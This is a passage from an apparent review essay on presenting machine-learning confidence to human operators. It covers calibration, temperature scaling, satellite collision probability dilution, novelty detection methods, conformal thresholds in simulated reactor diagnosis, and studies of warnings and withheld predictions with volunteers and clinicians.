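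Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, ran a larger and cleaner test. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant the aid was 90% or 60% likely to be right, and the labels were exactly calibrated. Students with the labels accepted 89% of the correct advice and rejected 72% of the wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for students without them.

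The students did use the labels. They accepted more of the correct advice when the aid was highly confident (91%, against 87% when somewhat confident), but they also caught fewer of its errors (64% against 74%). The two changes largely cancelled out. Tatasciore and colleagues also note that many of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots rejected all low-confidence advice. With two options, that is the right policy at 25% confidence, but it means rejecting some correct advice too.

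Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested how people use a displayed confidence rating. Forty-one students looked at simulated radar images for one second each and then saw an aid's confidence that a target was present. The ratings were 75%, 50% and 25%, and targets were present in that share of the images at each rating. With clear images, the students followed the ratings fairly closely, reporting a target in about 77%, 52% and 34% of cases. Their false-alarm rate on images without a target also rose with the aid's confidence, from 26% at the lowest rating to 63% at the highest.

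Spain and Bliss seem too harsh in treating the extra false alarms as a drawback of the display and a form of automation bias. If false alarms and misses are equally bad and the student can get no information from the image, then under the cost rule the student should report a target every time p is 0.75. This makes the false-alarm rate 100%, but the student is still right three times out of four. The effect of the aid's reputation is harder to defend. Some students had heard that the aid was an advanced expert system, and others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the display showed 50%, the first group reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images on average and the second in 12.8, although 50% meant the same thing for both groups.

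In a follow-up with 115 participants, Spain found that people also misread low numbers. A calibrated 25% chance of a target is a 75% chance that there is none, so it deserves as much trust as a reading of 75%. Participants seemed to think it meant the aid was inaccurate. Labelling the display "confidence" invites this mistake, and "chance that a target is present" would probably be safer.

Operators may also fail to use an accurate reading. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), people supervised a drone that looked for potholes. When bad weather made the drone unreliable, an on-screen indicator showed the drop in reliability, but people kept relying on the drone. They did better when an extra cue appeared just as they were trusting it too much.

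### Temperature scaling and rounding

In most of these experiments, participants saw confidence figures that the researchers had made accurate, but engineers have to obtain accurate figures from a real system. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a simulated cockpit that showed fighter pilots the chance that their automated aircraft would win a dogfight within 30 seconds. The figure was hard to compute, and Taylor concluded that it had to be reliable to be useful.

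Temperature scaling is a common way to calibrate neural detectors. Engineers collect labelled examples that were not in the training set and divide all the log-odds by one number, the temperature T. They choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on those examples. If the detector was overconfident, T is greater than 1 and every score moves towards 0.5. The table shows the effect on the missile detector.

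| Input | Log-odds | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 2 | Score at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar cue | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.813 | 0.727 |
| Three cues, never seen together | 8.83 | 0.99985 | 0.988 | 0.950 |

At T = 2 the new combination's score falls below the threshold of 0.999, so the operator would no longer act on it. It still ranks above the familiar cue, as it would at any temperature, because dividing by the same positive number never changes the order. If a false alarm were only 19 times as bad as a miss, the threshold would be 0.95, and at T = 2 the operator would act on the new combination but not on the familiar cue. Lowering the combination's score to 0.95, the correct probability for a single cue, requires T = 3, which also lowers the familiar cue's score to 0.727.

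The engineers would probably not choose either temperature. In the example, inputs with one cue score 0.95 and contain a launch 95% of the time, so their scores are already calibrated. If the labelled examples are of this kind, the best T is 1, and the new combination keeps its score of 0.99985. Temperature scaling can correct only the miscalibration that appears in the labelled examples. More flexible methods, which fit a curve to the scores instead of dividing by one number, have the same limitation.

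A display that rounds to whole percentages loses information, because it shows 100% for every score of at least 0.995. That score corresponds to odds of 199 to 1, and ln 199 is 5.29, so all log-odds above about 5.3 look the same. An operator with a threshold of 0.999 can't tell whether "100%" means 0.996, which is too low, or 0.99985. Low scores have the same problem. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.001, but a score of 0.004, which is above it, appears as 0%.

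Showing the odds would avoid this, since one error in 250 looks quite different from one in 6,860. But it may not help people make better decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two studies by Bartlett and McCarley in which an aid displayed its certainty as a rating, a ratio such as 39:1, or a percentage, and none of the three formats improved how people used the aid. For a novel input, extra digits would also add precision to a wrong number.

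### When poor tracking makes a collision look unlikely

A deeper objection applies even to correctly computed probabilities. It comes from satellite operators, who have to decide whether to move a satellite when another object is about to pass close by. They call such a pass a conjunction, a different sense of the word from the novel conjunctions of familiar parts. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines probability dilution, an effect in which, beyond a certain point, worse tracking data lower the computed probability of a collision.

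In the simplest version of the calculation, R is the combined radius of the two objects, D is the predicted distance between them at their closest, and S is the typical error in that prediction. Analysts spread a bell-shaped distribution of width S around the predicted position. The collision probability is the share of that distribution inside a circle of radius R.

Suppose R is 5 metres and D is 25 metres. With an error of 8 metres, the collision probability is about 0.2%. It rises to about 1.5% at an error of 17.5 metres, as more of the distribution reaches the circle. Larger errors then lower the probability without making the satellites any safer. It falls to 0.12% at 100 metres and 0.002% at 800 metres, because the distribution has become so wide that hardly any of it lies inside the circle.

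The computed probability is highest when the data point to a direct hit, so that D = 0. It is then:

p = 1 − e^(−R²/(2S²))

If the tracking error is ten times the two objects' combined radius, the analyst will always compute at least a 99.5% chance of safety, even if the objects are heading straight for each other. Balch and colleagues say that ratios above ten are normal, since satellites are metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

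The cost rule suggests acting on very small probabilities. A group at NASA's Goddard centre treats any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would catch 91.2% of real head-on collisions when the error is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, and 64.8% when it is twenty times. Above about 34 times, it would catch none, because the computed probability cannot reach the threshold whatever the data. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that happens once the error exceeds about 170 metres.

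These low probabilities may still be calibrated, since most close passes end harmlessly. But a reading of 0.1% can come from precise tracking that shows a miss or from poor tracking that shows almost nothing, and the operator can't tell which from the number alone. If the tracking is poor, another radar measurement could easily change the decision, so it is worth waiting for one if there is time. A missile detector's score of 0.01 is ambiguous in the same way if, as Kang and colleagues found, outputs often drift towards the base rate on strange inputs.

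Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a basic rule of probability. The probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 1, so when poor data lower the first, they raise the second by the same amount. Their false confidence theorem generalises this to any method that turns data into a probability distribution, with a finite peak, over a continuous quantity. Whatever the true value of the quantity, there is a false statement about it to which the method will give at least 99% belief at least 95% of the time. The same holds for any other level of belief and frequency below 100%.

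The proof uses a region around the true value, small enough that the distribution almost never puts more than 1% of its probability there. The statement "the true value lies outside this region" is false, but the distribution nearly always gives it a probability of at least 99%.

Many of these false statements are harmless. If we are nearly certain that a table's length is not within a billionth of a metre of a particular value, and that value turns out to be the actual length, nobody is misled. Balch and colleagues accept that we have to check case by case whether the affected statements matter in practice. "These satellites will miss each other" clearly matters. The theorem also does not apply directly to a detector that only decides whether a target is present, because a yes-or-no question has no arbitrarily small regions. But the detector's two probabilities must still add up to 1, so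 a low score for "missile" is automatically a high score for "no missile".

Balch and colleagues go further and conclude that it is not generally safe to compute the probability of a non-random event, which is a stronger claim than their example requires. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, says that anyone with genuine prior information should surely use it. A detector's operators may have such information about familiar inputs, from a long record of outcomes. They usually don't have it for novel inputs, so the objection is strongest there.

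### Ranges, caps and past cases

One reply is to show two numbers. In the theory that Balch and colleagues use, *belief* in a claim measures the evidence for it, and *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief in its opposite. The range from belief to plausibility for a collision might be 0 to 0.005 with good tracking but 0 to 0.9 with poor tracking, which gives little evidence either way. Martin warns that dropping the rule that belief in a claim and belief in its opposite must add up to 1 is not enough. The method must also meet a condition he calls validity, which limits how often false claims get high belief.

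For satellites, Balch and colleagues propose that analysts draw a region around the predicted position, wide enough to contain the true position with a known frequency. Operators then move the satellite if the region includes a possible collision. In the simplified two-dimensional case, a region three standard deviations wide contains the true position 98.9% of the time, so operators would miss at most 1.1% of real collisions. But the method also produces more false alarms. With a standard deviation of 800 metres, operators would have to move the satellite for every pass predicted to come within about 2.4 kilometres.

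The missile detector could also show a range, from 0.95 if the three cues are fully redundant to 0.99985 if they are independent. The threshold of 0.999 lies within this range, so the decision depends on how redundant the cues are, which cannot be determined from the training data. But the detector would first have to detect that it had no data on this combination of cues, and even this range would be too narrow if a glint caused them.

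Another option is to cap the score at what the detector's record can support. If a detector has made no errors in n cases with top scores, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. Three hundred such cases could justify displaying "above 99%" but nothing higher. A score of 0.99985 would need more than 20,000 cases without an error. A cap at 0.99 would stop anyone with a threshold of 0.999 from acting on the score alone, which seems sensible for a decision with a threshold that high. But the cap would be the same for familiar and novel inputs, and 300 successes with familiar inputs are weak evidence of how the detector will perform on a new combination.

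The display could instead report what happened in similar past cases. The Goddard group already uses past close passes to set its thresholds. Balch and colleagues object that the right threshold changes with the quality of the tracking data, so operators would need a different one for each pass. Showing the number of cases as well as the frequency partly answers this objection, since "19 of 20" and "1,900 of 2,000" are both 95% but the second is stronger evidence. The result also depends on what counts as similar. The missile detector's display would read about 95% if a past case had to share only one cue with the current input, but it would have no cases to report if a past case had to share all three.

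## The case for warning that the input is unfamiliar

A display that shows a range of probabilities or a count of similar past cases first needs a way to check whether the training data covers the current input. Supporters of novelty flags would show the operator the result of that check. The score estimates only how likely the target is to be present, and an operator has good reason to trust it only if the training data contains similar inputs.

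*Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2023) applies this idea to software that advises the operators of nuclear reactors. The software uses neural networks to estimate reactor conditions that the operators can't observe directly. Wang and colleagues propose a separate "data coverage assessment" that labels each input as covered or uncovered by the training data.

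Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish detecting unfamiliar inputs from detecting wrong predictions on familiar ones. Suppose a tumour detector gives 0.5 to a chest X-ray with a faint shadow, and its training data contained thousands of such shadows, half of them tumours. The score is accurate, and the doctor needs a sharper image or another test. Now suppose the detector was trained only on adults and gives 0.98 to a child's X-ray. The doctor needs to know that the training data contained no children. If the designers instead lowered the child's score to 0.5, the doctor could not tell an unfamiliar input from a familiar but ambiguous one.

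### Novelty scores from the detector's own outputs

The simplest novelty score is 1 minus the highest score the detector gives any class. It takes almost no computation, but it is too low when the detector is overconfident. In the missile example, the novelty score is 0.05 for one familiar cue and 0.00015 for the three cues that never occurred together, which makes the new combination look much more familiar than the single cue.

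The energy score uses the logits before the softmax function turns them into scores:

E = −ln(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

An input with higher energy is treated as more novel. Logits of 10 and 0 give the same top score as logits of 2 and −8, 0.99995, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. Their energies are −10 and −2, so energy can identify an input that activates the network weakly even when the score is saturated. But if the "no launch" logit in the missile example stays at 0, the energy is −3.0 for one cue and −8.8 for all three, so the new combination again looks more familiar than one cue alone.

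Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested output-based methods on 14 image networks trained on ImageNet. At a threshold that 95% of familiar images passed, an average of more than 60% of novel images also passed. The methods also confused familiar photographs with novel ones when the photographs showed several objects, because having more than one correct label makes a network uncertain. A novel image had only about a 0.6 chance of getting a higher novelty score than one of these photographs, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Li and colleagues argue that output-based methods measure uncertainty about which label to choose, and that a novel input may not cause that uncertainty.

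### Distance from the training examples

Another approach is to measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training examples. Engineers run the training examples through the network and record their features. They then calculate the average μ of each feature and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance d of a new input with features h is given by:

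d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

If there are several classes, engineers usually calculate an average for each and use the smallest distance.

Take two features, x and y, standardised so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data. Suppose their correlation r is 0.95, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. The formula becomes:

d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

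For the input (2, 2), d² = (4 − 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975 = 4.1, so the distance is about 2.0. For (2, −2), d² = (4 + 7.6 + 4) / 0.0975 = 160, so the distance is about 12.6. Taken alone, each feature is equally ordinary in both inputs, two standard deviations from its average. The input (2, −2) is unusual because x − y is 4, while in training x − y had a standard deviation of only 0.32.

The detector's score may not reflect this at all. If the log-odds are 3x, both inputs score 0.998.

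Engineers choose a threshold distance above which the system warns the operator. If the two features follow a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of familiar inputs lie within a distance of 2.45. A threshold of 2.45 would flag (2, −2) but not (2, 2). It would also flag 5% of familiar inputs, and how much these false alarms matter depends on how rare novel inputs are. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) counts the choice of distance and threshold among the basic difficulties of the field.

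The example works only if the features preserve the relation between the two measurements. If a later layer kept the size of each feature but dropped its sign, both inputs would become (2, 2), and no distance calculated from that layer could separate them. Training does little to preserve information that does not help a network tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, since the task did not require the network to distinguish the two. A dog image had only a 0.54 chance of getting a higher Mahalanobis novelty score than a familiar image.

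A relation can also be preserved in the features but have little effect on the distance. Real networks have hundreds of features, most of which don't indicate whether a particular input is novel. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that worked best for detecting one collection of novel images, detection improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But in one network they examined, the combinations that helped with one collection made detection worse on the others, and engineers can't know in advance which novel inputs will arrive.

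In another test, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with one that treats all features as uncorrelated and equally variable, and detection of novel images steadily improved. Under that assumption, (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a distance of 2.83. An engineer who chose the setting with the best average results could therefore remove the sensitivity to broken correlations that made the Mahalanobis distance attractive.

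Covariance also describes only pairs of features. Suppose a detector has three cues, each coded as 1 if present and −1 if absent. In the training data, either exactly two cues are present or none are, and the four possible patterns are equally common. Every pair of cues is then uncorrelated. An input with all three cues never appears in the training data, but its Mahalanobis distance from the training mean is 1.73, the same as that of every training example.

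A nearest-neighbour score would detect this case. It measures the distance to the closest training example, or to the k-th closest so that a single odd example has less influence. That distance is 2 for the input with all three cues and 0 for a familiar pattern. Engineers must store the features of the whole training set to use this method, and it depends on the quality of those features as much as the Mahalanobis distance does.

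### Estimated density

A density method trains a separate generative model to estimate how common inputs of each kind are in the training data, and flags an input if its estimated density p(x) is low. Salehi and colleagues report that some of these models give higher densities to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, so the method can fail to answer the operator's second question even though it seems to address it directly.

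Density is a poor measure of what is typical when an input consists of many numbers. Suppose an input consists of 1,000 independent measurements, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A blank input, with every measurement at exactly 0, has the highest density, but almost all real inputs lie about 32 units away from it, and nothing like it occurs in practice.

Li and colleagues object to using density to detect unfamiliar inputs, even when the density estimate is perfect. Suppose familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The familiar density is the same at 2 and −2. But the novel source is about 7.4 times as likely as the familiar one to produce an input near 2, and about 400 times less likely to produce one near −2. A method would need some information about the novel source to separate the two.

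This objection is stronger against a tool for identifying where inputs come from than against a novelty flag. An operator wants to know whether the detector was trained on enough similar inputs to support its score, and it was trained on few inputs near −2, too. Li and colleagues conclude that using a detector trained only on familiar data to find novel inputs is "fundamentally flawed". Their experiments show that a missing flag is weak evidence that an input is familiar, but not that a flag is worthless when it appears.

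### Setting the threshold in reactor diagnosis

Aseeri (2026), in *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, describes SCOPE, a system that diagnoses simulated accidents at a nuclear power plant. Aseeri sets its threshold for rejecting an input according to how many false alarms are acceptable at the plant, where a false alarm means rejecting a kind of accident that was in the training data. SCOPE was trained on four families of accident: loss of coolant, a ruptured steam-generator tube, a break in the main steam line and a break in the feedwater line. The test added other kinds of event. Five of these had 82 to 101 simulated runs each, but six had only one run, too few to support conclusions.

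SCOPE's network converts each five-minute window of sensor readings into 32 numbers. It is trained to place windows from the same family close together and windows from different families far apart. The novelty score is the distance from a new window to its fifth-nearest training window, and a run's score is the highest among its windows.

The threshold is set by split-conformal calibration. Aseeri set aside 142 runs of the four known families and ranked their novelty scores. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is the 136th lowest score. If a new run of a known accident comes from the same source as these, its score is equally likely to take any of the 143 places in the combined ranking. Only seven of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 7/143, or 4.9%. This limit holds however the scores are distributed.

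Simulated runs may not be perfectly interchangeable, so Aseeri added a safety margin that tightened the 5% limit to 3.3%. The results cover the five well-represented unfamiliar families and are averaged over five training runs of the network.

| False-alarm limit | Observed false alarms | Unfamiliar accidents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, with margin | 6.2% | 82.8% |
| 5%, with margin | 3.8% | 80.9% |
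| 1%, without margin | 1.0% | 63.3% |
| 1%, with margin | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, 142 runs were too few to support such a strict limit, so the formula gave an infinite threshold and SCOPE flagged nothing.

The 80.9% is an average of very uneven results. SCOPE flagged practically every run in four of the families, typically after about 290 seconds, as soon as it had a full window of readings. It flagged only 8.8% of runs in the fifth, moderator dilution, a slow change that stays close to the known accidents. The standard deviation across the five trained networks was 19.7 percentage points, which is possible only if one network flagged about 44% of these runs and the other four flagged almost none. A plant that installed one of those four would have had almost no warning of this kind of event.

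Aseeri also withheld each of the four known families in turn. SCOPE flagged nearly all runs in three of them, but only 36% of main steam line breaks, which resemble the remaining families. The five main unfamiliar families were all single faults, so the results don't show how well SCOPE would detect two familiar faults at once.

With the same network, the nearest-neighbour score distinguished unfamiliar runs from known ones better than the alternatives did. It had a 0.88 chance of rating an unfamiliar run as more novel than a known one, compared with 0.82 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.80 for energy and 0.78 for the maximum score. These figures varied by 0.05 to 0.08 between training runs, so the order of the last three is uncertain.

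Conformal calibration limits only false alarms about known accidents, not missed novel accidents, because it uses no examples of novel ones. Sensor drift, ageing equipment or an operator's intervention could also make real runs differ from the simulated ones, and Aseeri recommends recalibrating regularly on recent plant data. The study involved no operators. SCOPE replaces its diagnosis with the label "OOD" when a run exceeds the threshold, but a designer could use the same threshold to show a warning beside the diagnosis.

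### What to write on the flag

A label such as "OOD" doesn't tell an operator what is unfamiliar or what to do about it. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed four radiologists and four other physicians mock-ups of a system that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Some of the X-rays appeared to be of children, and some of these had a red box and a short phrase warning that the image was unlike the training data. All four non-radiologists wanted such warnings in future, but only one radiologist did.

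The comments show how easily people misunderstand a flag. One doctor had to read it several times. Another said "The confidence really says everything that I need to know", the misunderstanding that supporters of a separate flag want to prevent. A third thought the system was making excuses. One doctor thought a related alert, shown when the system had focused on an odd part of the image, meant that the system had reached an exceptionally brilliant conclusion. The flag should therefore state plainly that the score is less reliable than usual.

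The warning should also state how the input is unfamiliar. One of the doctors who liked the warning had worked out that the system had dealt with few children. The others would not have had to work this out if the message had said, "This appears to be a child; the training images were of adults." Software can't produce that message from a distance alone. In the example with two features, it could report that x and y normally move together but don't here, but a network's features usually have no names to use in such a report. Designers may need separate checks for the differences they can anticipate, such as the patient's age or the model of scanner, and a general warning for the rest.

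The operator's response should depend on how the input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues distinguish changes that leave the correct label intact, such as images from a different hospital, from inputs that belong to none of the detector's classes. The detector may still diagnose images from a new scanner correctly, and engineers generally want it to handle such changes without flagging them all. But it cannot correctly diagnose a disease that isn't among its classes, however high its score.

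Flags should also show what the input is being compared with. Radensky and colleagues tested a longer flag that included typical training images, with and without pneumonia, but no participant found the images useful. The doctors already knew what pneumonia looks like. The nearest training examples might help more, because the operator could see how the current case differs from them, but the researchers did not test this.

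Radensky and colleagues suggest adding a recommendation to retrain the model on similar data. That would help the engineers but not a doctor with a patient waiting. The most useful next step for the operator is a check that does not depend on the same evidence. In the missile example, the flag could prompt the officer to check the position of the sun and a second satellite with a different line of sight.

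### Tests of warnings on users

Few researchers have tested novelty flags on people, even in 2025 and 2026. The most direct test is *Warnings and Endorsements* by DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, first circulated as a working paper in 2024. Participants adjusted an AI system's numerical predictions. They corrected familiar and unfamiliar cases by similar amounts, although ideally they would have corrected more when the input was unlike the training data. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who faced only one kind of case.

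In a second experiment, a warning on unfamiliar inputs reduced this error by 35%. An "endorsement" on familiar inputs reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. If the 49% applied to the first experiment's figures, people would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than those who faced only one kind of case. The warnings in *Warnings and Endorsements* also helped when a feature was only slightly outside its range in the training data. But a check on the range of each feature would not flag the input (2, −2). A display with endorsements would then label this input as familiar, which is worse than showing nothing.

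In 2025, Harris, Capiola and colleagues compared warnings about novel inputs with warnings about difficult familiar ones in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. They asked 130 people to correct a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. In each round, a yellow border indicating low confidence marked all five of the model's errors. One group saw errors on cats and dogs, while the other saw errors on different animals, such as squirrels.

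People in the squirrel group said they understood the model better, and they spent slightly less time on each correction (9.1 seconds against 9.6). They also corrected slightly fewer errors, 4.25 out of five compared with 4.57. Harris and colleagues suggest that people in this group may have become complacent, but also that the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Since the borders marked every error and nothing else, the experiment did not test how people respond when a flag is missing or wrong.

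*Safety Nudges* (2026) suggests that some users will ignore flags. It describes a study of real-time chatbot warnings about risks such as overconfidence and possible false statements. When users rated an overconfidence warning, they called it helpful 80% of the time, but most conversations continued without an explicit response to the warning. Participants said they checked important or doubtful claims more often, but the measure of direct scrutiny did not rise significantly.

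### Whether to keep the score visible

Radensky and colleagues asked six of the doctors in their study whether they wanted to see the system's suggestion when it was less reliable than usual. Two did not, and the other four wanted it in at least some situations. Several doctors said they disregarded the suggestion once they saw the warning about an unfamiliar input, so leaving the suggestion on the screen did not necessarily mislead them. But these doctors had time to think aloud about mock-ups, and they could see the X-ray. An operator who can't inspect the evidence has less to check a score of 99% against.

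If the score stays, the flag should be right next to it. The flag doesn't supply a new probability, so the operator has to decide without a reliable one. This matters less when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Suppose the officer with a threshold of 0.999 sees a flagged score of 0.99985, and a doctor with a threshold of 0.01 sees a flagged score of 0.001. If each ignores the score and assumes a probability anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the officer should not act and the doctor should order the scan. Each would have done the opposite by relying on the score, and in both cases the flag leads them to risk the less harmful mistake.

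## The case for withholding the prediction

A warning beside a visible score helps only if the operator then gives the score less weight. Supporters of abstention would hide unreliable scores instead, because they argue that seeing a wrong prediction makes operators more likely to make the same mistake. If a system could identify its least reliable predictions and hide them, operators would use their own judgment on those cases and still have the machine's help on the rest.

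This assumes that operators who know the machine is abstaining decide as they would without a machine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, point out that most evaluations build in this assumption, because researchers collect decisions from people and machines separately, then calculate how a team would have done. Experiments with real operators suggest that knowing the machine has abstained can make people's decisions better or worse. A notice of abstention made volunteers more accurate at one task, but clinicians who saw such a notice at another task missed more treatments than they had without AI.

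### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out in the 1950s when a system should decline to answer, and described the trade-off between errors and refusals in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Count a wrong prediction as a cost of 1, a right one as 0 and an abstention as c, which covers the operator's time and likely mistakes. If the most likely class has probability p_max, showing it has an expected cost of 1 − p_max. Abstaining is cheaper when that is more than c, or:

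p_max < 1 − c

If c is 0.2, the system abstains when the best class has a probability below 0.8. A detector with two possible answers therefore abstains on scores between 0.2 and 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that only the side of the threshold matters, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If c is 0.5 or more, a two-class system never abstains, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

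The same reasoning works when one mistake is worse than the other. For the doctor, a missed tumour is 99 times as bad as a needless scan, and we can assume that abstaining is half as bad as a needless scan. If p is the probability of a tumour and a needless scan counts as a loss of 1, reporting "no tumour" has an expected loss of 99p, reporting "tumour" has one of 1 − p, and abstaining has one of 0.5. Abstaining therefore has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 0.005 and 0.5. The range extends so low because the system can safely report "no tumour" only when it is nearly certain.

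The rule minimizes expected loss if the probabilities are correct, but if they are wrong, it can withhold good predictions and show bad ones.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

A selective predictor is a system that may decline to answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes it as a classifier plus a selection function, which gives each input a number and withholds the prediction if that number is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system shows a prediction, and selective accuracy is the share of those predictions that are right. Either figure alone can mislead, since a system that answers one easy case in a thousand can have perfect selective accuracy.

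Suppose a detector is right on 900 of 1,000 inputs and withholds 100 predictions. If it withholds exactly the 100 wrong ones, its accuracy on the rest, called selective accuracy, is 100%. If it chooses at random, selective accuracy stays at about 90%. If it withholds 60 wrong predictions and 40 correct ones, it is right on 860 of the remaining 900, or 95.6%. With the number withheld fixed at 100, selective accuracy depends only on the order in which the selection function ranks the inputs. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left selective accuracy largely unchanged, because it barely changes this order even with many classes.

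*ShiftGuard* (2026) credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with an algorithm that uses labelled examples to choose the threshold and guarantees an upper limit on the error rate among the predictions shown. As with the conformal threshold for reactor accidents, the guarantee holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples.

Chow's rule and most selective predictors ignore how good the operator is, but learning to defer takes this into account. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes the usual fallback in learning to defer as a human expert whose performance the method explicitly models. Suppose a detector is right on 75% of blurred X-rays and the doctor on 60%, while on X-rays with a certain bone lesion the detector is right on 90% and the doctor on 98%. A threshold of 0.8 would withhold the prediction on the blurred X-rays and show it on the lesions, which is the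 wrong choice in both cases. A system that had learned where the doctor is stronger would do the opposite. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) treats a fixed penalty for abstaining as the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every input.

In much of this research the machine decides alone on the cases it keeps. Where an operator makes every decision, the relevant comparison is between that operator's decisions with and without the prediction. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing the prediction on an input x as:

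VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

Here r₀ is the expected loss from people's decisions without the prediction and r₁ the expected loss with it. The best policy shows the prediction only where VoI is positive, and starts with the largest values if it can't show all of them. In data on people sorting genuine emails from fraudulent ones, accuracy was about 79% without a model's prediction and 76% with it. A policy that estimated VoI reached about 81% when it could show the prediction on up to 30% of emails. A simpler policy, which showed the prediction on the emails that looked hardest to classify, never did better than showing none, so the prediction doesn't necessarily help people with hard cases.

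### Volunteers looking for animals

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, 2021) tested how the wording of an abstention affects the people who receive the case. They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, many of which show no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. A group of models gave each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the system deferred to a person if the score fell within a middle band. Bondi and colleagues chose a band that deferred about 1% of the photographs, which they estimated would cut a month's human checking from about 302 hours to three.

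They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each of four messages. The models were right on exactly half of the 80. The participants knew that an AI system was involved and had practised with it, but did not know that it had deferred on every photograph. The table shows how often they correctly judged whether each photograph showed an animal. The two approximate figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

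| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Notice that the model deferred | 61.9% |
| Notice and the model's prediction | about 59% |
| No message | 58.4% |
| The model's prediction only | about 56% |

The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over no message. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they took the notice as a sign that the photograph was difficult, but they did not measure time or effort. The prediction lowered accuracy. On photographs that the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. The average under the other three messages was 50.6%.

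Showing people a prediction that is right half the time can do more harm than good. A correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points over no message, while a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Bondi and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between human and machine errors. Most people already agreed with the model where it was right, so its prediction could change few answers. Where the model was wrong, people were already close to guessing, and the less confident they were, the more they followed it.

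If these two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help on average only when the model was right more than about 63% of the time, since 0.63 × 5.1 is about equal to 0.37 × 8.7. In the full test set the model was right on 57.7% of the deferred photographs and 97.8% of the others, so the system was withholding predictions on roughly the right photographs. Withholding the prediction prevented some harm but did not make people able to find the animal. On the photographs that the model got wrong, people who did not see its prediction were right only 50.5% of the time.

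### Clinicians treating breathing failure

In a study revised in 2026, Jabbour and colleagues found a less favourable result with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous form of breathlessness. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each has its own standard treatment, so every case required three decisions. An AI model scored each cause from 0 to 100.

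Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. In the cases with AI, 125 clinicians saw all the model's scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them. Jabbour and colleagues chose which scores to withhold by checking the model's predictions against the known diagnoses. They marked 28 of 135 predictions for withholding. The model was right on only about 10% of these 28, which are the only predictions the table covers.

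| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed the increase in needless treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Patients who needed a treatment went without it in 42% of decisions, compared with 31% when the same clinicians had no AI. Jabbour and colleagues warn that in this illness a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one. If so, a hospital gains much less from withholding predictions than the overall accuracy suggests.

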